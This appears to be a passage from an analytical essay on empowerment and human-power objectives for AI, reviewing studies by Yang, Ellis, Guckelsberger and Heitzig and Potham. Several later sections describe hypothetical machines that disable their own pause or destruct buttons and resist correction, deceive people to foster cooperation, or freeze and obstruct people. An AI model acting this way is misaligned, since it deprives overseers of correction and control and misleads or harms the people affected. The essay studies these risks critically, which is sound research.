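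When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, groups with varied models and the ability to learn overloaded it more often than a simple group that chose at random. When it could serve more than about half, the sophisticated groups almost eliminated overload. Johnson also cites tests of larger commercial models in the same game, where the more capable ones did worse.

The comparison favours the simple group, though, because Johnson programmed its members to use the resource with a probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents, while the language models never learned the capacity. With a single place available, one version of the sophisticated group overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet some of its members won 84.2 per cent of the time. Agents that stay away score a point whenever the resource is overloaded, so these members probably won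 mostly by staying away. The experiment is evidence that clever agents can get in each other's way when places are scarce, but it doesn't show that taking a place benefits an agent.

### Trading programs

Wissner-Gross told io9 that people have already handed over trading, measured by volume, to specialized superhuman intelligences. He considered these programs competitive and largely indifferent to the human economy.

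Research on high-speed trading supports the claim about competition. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim studied two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When their prices briefly differ, the first trader to notice can profit. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders were spending more and more to compete for profits that faster trading didn't increase. Budish and colleagues argue that ordinary investors bear part of the cost, because dealers who expect to lose money to faster rivals offer worse prices to everyone.

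The claim about indifference is only partly right. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, found that fast traders respond to economic news and that their trades tend to push prices towards lasting values. The traders' programs are therefore connected to the human economy, even if they react only in the first moments after an announcement, but they can trade on unemployment figures without giving any weight to people who are out of work.

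Finance also complicates one reason for optimism about powerful machines. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* argues that predictions of harm often assume, with little examination, that advanced machines would represent the world much as people do. Machines that represented it very differently might not want what people want. But trading programs can raise savers' costs without wanting what savers want, because both use the same market. A machine with strange goals could leave people alone only if it could pursue those goals without using or disturbing the things people depend on.

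### Whether the total amount of freedom is fixed

Political philosophers have debated whether one person can gain freedom only if someone else loses it. Hillel Steiner argued that a society can redistribute liberty but can't increase or reduce the total. On his view, people are unfree to do something only if somebody else prevents them, and preventing them means controlling a place or object they would need to do it. If A takes control of B's field, B loses the freedom to use it and A gains that freedom.

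Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), reject the view that a society's total freedom is fixed. They measure people's overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to them, and they hold that the total can rise or fall.

In the example of two agents with ten units, theft's effect on total freedom depends on how we count. In bits, theft leaves the total at ten, as Steiner's thesis would suggest. But if we add up their futures, A and B have 64 between them when each owns five units and 1,025 after A has taken everything, so by that count theft makes the pair about 16 times freer. Joint production with equal shares raises the total by either count, from 10 bits to 14 and from 64 futures to 256.

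A defender of Steiner could answer that production gives people new abilities, whereas liberty concerns only who can prevent whom. On that definition, liberty might stay constant while A and B both become able to do far more. But prevention doesn't always benefit the person who does it. If A and B each put a padlock on a shed they used to share, and each keeps the only key to their own lock, neither can get in without the other. The defender would have to say that they now control the shed jointly, which is true but doesn't help either of them when the other is away.

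An agent's abilities count toward its options, so an agent that maximizes its options can gain without anyone else losing. But this doesn't protect B, because A seizes B's units whenever doing so gives A more than its share of the joint product, even if the total is smaller.

Having A maximize the path entropy of both agents together would not be enough either. The number of joint futures is A's number times B's, so it is 32 × 32 = 1,024 when each has five units and 1,024 × 1 = 1,024 when A has all ten. An agent maximizing this joint measure would want the 14 units produced, but it would be indifferent between sharing them equally and leaving B with none.

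## Putting other people's options into the objective

The agent that seized its neighbour's resources did so because B's options counted for nothing in its objective. Suppose we add them, with a weight w, so that A maximizes

bits open to A + w × bits open to B.

Seizing everything still gives A 10 bits and B none, for a score of 10. Producing 14 units together and sharing them equally scores 7 + 7w, so A will share if w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If joint production is impossible, leaving B alone scores 5 + 5w, so A refrains from theft only if w is above 1, meaning that it cares more about B's options than about its own.

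In the Edge essay, Wissner-Gross proposes, as a safety measure, that machines maximize humanity's freedom instead of their own. This is the far end of the scale, which leaves A's bits out of the sum. But humanity is not a single agent with a single set of futures, so a designer following this proposal has to decide whose actions count, whose future those actions should influence, and how much one person's options weigh against another's.

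### Whose actions, whose future and which sign

Empowerment makes these decisions easy to see because its formula specifies who acts and who observes. When one party does both, the formula measures that party's own options, whether it is the machine or a person. When the machine acts and the person observes, the formula measures transfer empowerment, which is how much the machine can influence what happens to the person.

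Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used all three quantities to control a character in a dungeon game. At each turn, the character takes the action with the highest expected value of

α_A E_A + α_P E_P + α_T E_T.

E_A is the character's own empowerment, E_P is the player's, E_T is the character's transfer empowerment over the player, and the α's are weights. In earlier work, a character that also maximized the player's empowerment behaved like a companion. For the 2018 study, the researchers gave the player's empowerment a negative weight. They started with weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 and a horizon of three steps, and the character became an adversary. Other settings produced characters ranging from opportunists to "super-villains".

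An injury might not affect a character's options within three steps, so Guckelsberger and colleagues made wounded characters less effective. At half health, half of a character's actions fail. The researchers evaluated the adversary by describing what it did in a few levels they had designed, so the study shows that the formula can produce hostile behaviour but not how reliably.

The small positive weight on transfer empowerment keeps the character close enough to the player to interfere later. A companion with the same term would gain from influence over the person, however it used that influence. A designer who cares only about the person's freedom would have to leave the term out.

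The doorway example shows how much depends on the sign. This time a person decides whether to leave the room, and a machine may be in the way. If the person can see afterwards where both of them are, the person's empowerment is:

| What the machine does | Person's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Stands wherever the person tells it to | 1.58 bits |
| Keeps out of the way | 1 bit |
| Moves at random | 0.5 bits |
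| Always stands in the doorway | 0 bits |

When A maximized its own empowerment in this house, it preferred an obedient B most. The formula now uses the person's empowerment instead of A's, so a machine that maximizes it will follow the person's instructions, and one that minimizes it will block the door.

Wissner-Gross expected Asimov's laws to follow from his proposal, and the table shows roughly how they could. Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. An injury reduces what a person can do, an obedient machine adds to it, and a destroyed machine can't help anyone. Salge and Polani compared empowerment with the laws in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe that work as a deeper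 discussion of the single-human case.

The formula doesn't preserve Asimov's order of priority, though. If someone orders a very useful machine to destroy itself, obeying would deprive that person of all the options the machine could have provided later. The machine may therefore refuse, which puts self-protection above obedience.

### Helping one person without knowing their goal

This approach is attractive because the machine doesn't have to know what a person wants. But empowerment is hard to compute, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Heitzig and Potham explain that Du and colleagues (2020) measured how varied the final states were when the person acted at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) maximized the number of choices available to the other agent. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this a simpler computation because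 it depends only on the agent's states. Myers and colleagues (2024) used *effective* empowerment, the information a person's actions actually carry into the future, without searching for the way of acting that would carry the most. They trained a neural network to estimate it.

Most of these experiments took place in grids or simple video games. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code to programmers. Such assistants often write a long block of code that starts well but later relies on a wrong guess, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

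They trained it as follows:

1. Take a program that a person wrote, and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely the person's next words were, given everything before the cut.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, word by word, and stop just before the product falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly the words up to that point.

For example, if the threshold is one half and each word has a probability of 0.9, the assistant suggests six words. If four next words are equally likely, it suggests nothing, because each has a probability of only a quarter.

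In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests where a second language model simulated the programmer, the success rate on difficult problems was on average 192 per cent higher than with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

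This is a small study, and people may have liked the assistant only because it interrupted them less. The method also doesn't measure what a programmer could do. It assumes that people gain influence when they reach a point where their next step is hard to predict. That is reasonable for code, where unpredictable steps are often design decisions, but a programmer's next step is also hard to predict when they have no idea what to do.

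### The effect on a bystander

All these assistants served one person. Yang and colleagues asked how such an assistant affects a bystander. Their assistant maximizes the user's options rather than its own, so any harm it does to the bystander comes from serving the user, not from selfishness.

The user, the bystander and the assistant share a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, score a point on arrival, and then get a new goal on another square. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. When it maximizes empowerment, the assistant has no information about anyone's goal.

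To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each of that person's possible first moves and then has everyone move at random until three steps have passed. It then works out how much the first move reveals about where the person ended up. The assistant learns by trial and error to keep the user's score high over episodes of 50 steps. The bystander's score plays no part in the training. Afterwards, Yang and colleagues compare it with the bystander's score alongside an assistant that acts at random:

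D = J_B(random assistant) − J_B(trained assistant).

J_B is the bystander's empowerment summed over the episode, with later steps counting for less. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. They also trained a second kind of assistant, which infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. The percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander was:

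| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the upper two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the lower two are too large to be. The assistant's objective therefore had the greatest effect when the assistant could do the most. But greater ability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user and so is less likely to harm the bystander by accident.

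The assistants disempowered the bystander in several ways. One, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another used boxes to build a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and an assistant that could have moved the box didn't, because moving it never helped the user. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so the measure doesn't distinguish harming the bystander from failing to help.

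In the last row, where the assistant could freeze the bystander, it caused disempowerment in nearly every layout when it pursued the user's inferred goal, but in only about a quarter when it maximized the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, so it freezes the bystander. The empowerment-maximizing assistant calculates the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moves at random. They argue that its calculation already accounts for these movements, so it has no reason to stop them.

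That explanation seems incomplete, because in the doorway example A also expected B to move at random, yet still gained half a bit of empowerment by locking B away. How the program estimates the user's score may matter more than that expectation. If the imagined bystander keeps moving at random even when the assistant has just frozen the real one, freezing can't raise the user's estimated score. The bystander would be free only because of a shortcut in the calculation, and an assistant with a more accurate estimate might learn to freeze people. The random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander sometimes, which lowers the baseline in that row.

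We also shouldn't read the percentages as estimates of how often this happens elsewhere. The program that generates the layouts finds places where the user can be trapped, puts boxes beside the user, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user starts out badly needing help and the bystander has a lot to lose.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Suppose an assistant takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than a random assistant would. If η is the total excess over an episode, each such action costs the bystander at least δ, and everything else the assistant does gives back at most ε, then the bystander loses overall whenever

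ηδ > ε.

For example, if an excess of ten such actions each takes 0.2 bits from the bystander, the bystander is worse off unless the assistant makes up at least 2 bits elsewhere. This is mostly arithmetic, but it explains why the layout alone doesn't determine the result. A layout may offer many chances to help the user in ways that harm the bystander, and the result depends on how often the assistant takes them.

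The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, weighting the two people equally. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

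Yang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Still, the assistant respected the bystander's options at the user's expense only after the researchers wrote those options into the objective.

### Adding up many people's power

A machine that served humanity would have to balance the options of billions of people, and simply adding those options up can produce very bad results. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, designed an objective for this case.

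They begin with goals. A goal is a set of situations that a person might want to bring about, and the machine considers many possible goals without guessing which one the person actually has. For each goal g, it estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. It takes account of the person's mistakes, habits and beliefs about what others will do. The person's power, in bits, is

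W = log₂ Σ V(g)².

Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, puts four goals within reach, each with probability ½. The squared probabilities sum to 4 × ¼ = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0, so that choice is worth 0 bits.

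To combine people, Heitzig and Potham turn each person's power into a penalty, which is large when the person has little power and shrinks towards zero as their power grows:

U = −(2^(−W₁) + 2^(−W₂) + …)^1.1.

Every additional bit halves a person's penalty, so the first bits count far more than later ones. Suppose a machine divides resources between two people, and each unit gives its owner one bit:

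| Bits for each person | Total bits | Sum of the two penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 13 and 1 | 14 | 0.50 |
| 7 and 7 | 14 | 0.02 |

A machine that maximized the total would be indifferent between the first two divisions and between the last two. Heitzig and Potham's machine strongly prefers the equal ones, and even prefers 5 and 5 to 13 and 1, although the unequal division has four more bits in total. Heitzig and Potham penalize inequality because they don't want the machine to concentrate power among a few people. They also want to protect a person's last choice. If two people have one bit each, their penalties add up to 1. Taking away one person's bit raises that person's penalty alone to 1, so no amount of power for the other person can make up for it.

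This protection weakens as the number of people grows. If three people have one bit each, their penalties add up to 1.5. If the machine takes one person's bit and raises the other two to three bits each, the sum falls to 1.25, so the machine would do it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from a list of desirable properties and include a parameter ξ for the strength of this protection, by multiplying W by ξ in each exponent. They prove that taking one person's last bit can't be made up by gains to k others who also have one bit each, provided that

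k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

The 2025 version sets ξ to 1, which protects people against only one other person's gains. Protecting them against the gains of eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. At that setting, one person with slightly less power than each of the others could outweigh all of them combined.

The exponent of 1.1 makes the machine less likely to trade a sharp fall in people's power at one time for more power at another. Its objective also counts people's power in later periods, with slightly less weight than their power now.

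Finally, Heitzig and Potham don't want the machine to maximize this objective fully. They argue that any formula for power will leave something out, and that a machine that pushes the formula to its limit may badly damage whatever is missing. Instead, the machine chooses each action with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's expected long-term value, which is always negative. With β at 5, as in their experiment, an action whose value is twice as far below zero as another's is 32 times less likely. This seems wise, but the machine will sometimes take an action with a lower expected value. In a choice between those two actions, it would take the worse one about three times in a hundred, which matters if one mistake would be irreversible.

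### What such a machine would do

Heitzig and Potham worked out the machine's likely behaviour in several small models. One prediction is that it won't offer people as many options as possible. If it offers a menu of k options to someone who chooses imperfectly, the best number is approximately

k = e^b − 1,

where b measures how reliably the person picks what they want. For b = 2, this gives about six. By their formula, a menu of six is then worth about 1.1 bits to the person, while menus of two or twenty are worth only about 0.6. A machine that maximized ordinary empowerment would keep adding options, because that measure ignores human error.

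The machine would also check that people mean what they say. In the 2026 model, where a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1 per cent, the machine does best by asking for confirmation once. It would eventually carry out even an irreversible order, because otherwise the person could never achieve the goal behind it. Where possible, it would commit itself to responding predictably to commands, since people can do more with a machine whose behaviour they can foresee.

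Other predictions are less comforting. A machine that does research might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it serves. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate. Suppose everyone would join a project only if they expected the others to join. The machine could tell each person that the rest had already agreed, and if the lie worked, everyone's power would rise. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure such behaviour is undesirable, because the machine would do it only when it increased human power as they measure it. But that argument relies on a measure they chose not to maximize fully because of its gaps. They do suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about others.

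The machine would usually let people pause it, but in most versions of the model it would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considers itself useful enough, it may disable the pause button as well. Turner and colleagues derived a tendency to avoid shutdown for agents with many different goals, and the same tendency appears here in a machine that serves only other people's goals.

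In their 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and a simulated person in a small grid. The person's goal was to reach a square behind a locked door, but the robot had no information about this and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. If it had stayed in the doorway, the person would have been no freer than before. With only one person in the grid, the experiment couldn't test the rules for sharing power among many. In the 2026 paper, they leave further empirical tests to a companion paper and call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

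### Influence over the wrong things

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines how much the choice of measure matters. It compares empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's individual power and with goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens.

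Suppose a machine can build one of two control panels for someone in a wheelchair. One panel opens any of four doors, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. The other opens no doors but sets a display to any of 1,000 patterns, which gives about 10 bits. A machine that maximizes the person's empowerment will build the second panel, even if the person only wants to leave the room.

Goal revelation avoids this mistake but allows another. Suppose the machine builds the panel with the doors and then crosses the wires, so that each button opens the wrong door. If the person keeps pressing the button labelled for the door they want, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell from the open door which one they wanted. Revelation stays at 2 bits although the person never gets the right door. People would probably learn the new wiring, but until then only a measure of whether they achieve their goals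 will detect the fault.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high individual power guarantees some goal revelation, and that goal revelation can never exceed empowerment. Neither guarantee holds in reverse, so a person can have a great deal of empowerment and still be unable to achieve anything they want. In simulations of random environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. These environments excluded both the useless panel and the crossed wires by design, so neither caused the disagreement.

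This favours measures based on goals over measures based on information alone. But the machine then depends on a list of possible goals that somebody has to write. If the list leaves out privacy, for instance, the machine can remove people's privacy without lowering their measured power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself.

### When people want fewer options

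A couple who spend their savings on a year of travel end up with less money and probably fewer options. An assistant that maximized their long-term options would advise them to stay at home. If they decided to go anyway, it might try to make the tickets hard to buy. In an online discussion of human empowerment as a goal for AI, Zhao gives a much more serious example: someone who wants to die, can't, and feels worse and worse. Zhao concludes that human empowerment isn't safe to maximize and that a machine must also consider what people want.

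Heitzig and Potham's objective handles some of these cases better, since it values the ability to achieve a goal even if achieving it closes off others. But it also counts people's future power, and they expect their machine to give people the means to harm themselves only if the machine believes they most probably won't use those means. That may be right for a confused or desperate person, but the machine would also deny rope to a mountaineer who fully intends to climb.

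One response is to let the machine learn what people want. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to goals a person seems likely to have and updating the weights as the machine learns. The couple could then have their trip. But the machine would become more like Yang and colleagues' goal-directed assistants, which froze bystanders to clear the user's way. To avoid freezing bystanders, it would have to include their goals too.

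A machine could also increase people's measured power by changing the people. Heitzig and Potham deliberately give it a reason to help people make better decisions, and they expect it to teach skills and provide information. But the formula doesn't require that people remain the way they want to be, so the machine could also increase their measured power by making them more single-minded, if single-minded people achieved more of the goals on its list.

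### Weights without a neutral setting

Suppose that closing a door would raise a user's options from 2 bits to 3 and lower a bystander's from 1 bit to none. Adding up bits gives the same total either way. Adding up futures favours closing the door, because the user gains four and the bystander loses one. Heitzig and Potham's penalties favour leaving it open, because they sum to 0.75 with the door open and 1.125 with it closed. The three rules give different answers even though each treats the two people equally, in that swapping their names changes nothing.

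Giving everyone the same weight also doesn't settle who "everyone" is. With one user and ten bystanders, an equal sum makes the user one person among eleven, and few people would pay for such an assistant. But if the weights favour the user, people who can afford the best assistants gain options while others lose them. Yang and colleagues point out that an assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd. The designers of a machine that serves all of humanity would also have to decide whether to count people who don't exist yet. If they do, the machine could raise a sum of options by increasing the population. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, every additional person adds a penalty, so the machine would have a reason to prefer fewer people.

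Some weights are still better than others. A rule that lets one person's thirteenth bit outweigh another's only choice is hard to defend. But designers can't derive the weights from the idea of freedom alone, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about them.

### The guardian's own power

A machine with human options in its objective can respect people and still hold enormous power over them. To protect everyone's options, it has to judge who threatens them and be able to stop those people. It also decides which options people have. By Pettit's standard of freedom as non-domination, people under such a machine would be unfree even if it treated them kindly.

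A defender could answer that someone will always hold power, and that a guardian whose objective is human freedom is better than one with any other objective. That may well be true if the objective is right and the machine pursues it as intended. But if the designers have made a mistake, people need to be able to correct it, and the machine will evaluate their attempt using the faulty objective. With the wrong list of goals, it could disable the pause button to protect people from a correction that, by its calculation, would reduce their power.

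To help with part of this problem, Heitzig and Potham propose making the machine assume that, with some small probability, it will start to act at random or even try to minimize human power. It would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it, and perhaps to give them locks that it can't open and a switch that it can't disable. If the designers set this probability too low, the machine would keep the switch for itself, and if they set it too high, the machine would make itself nearly useless.
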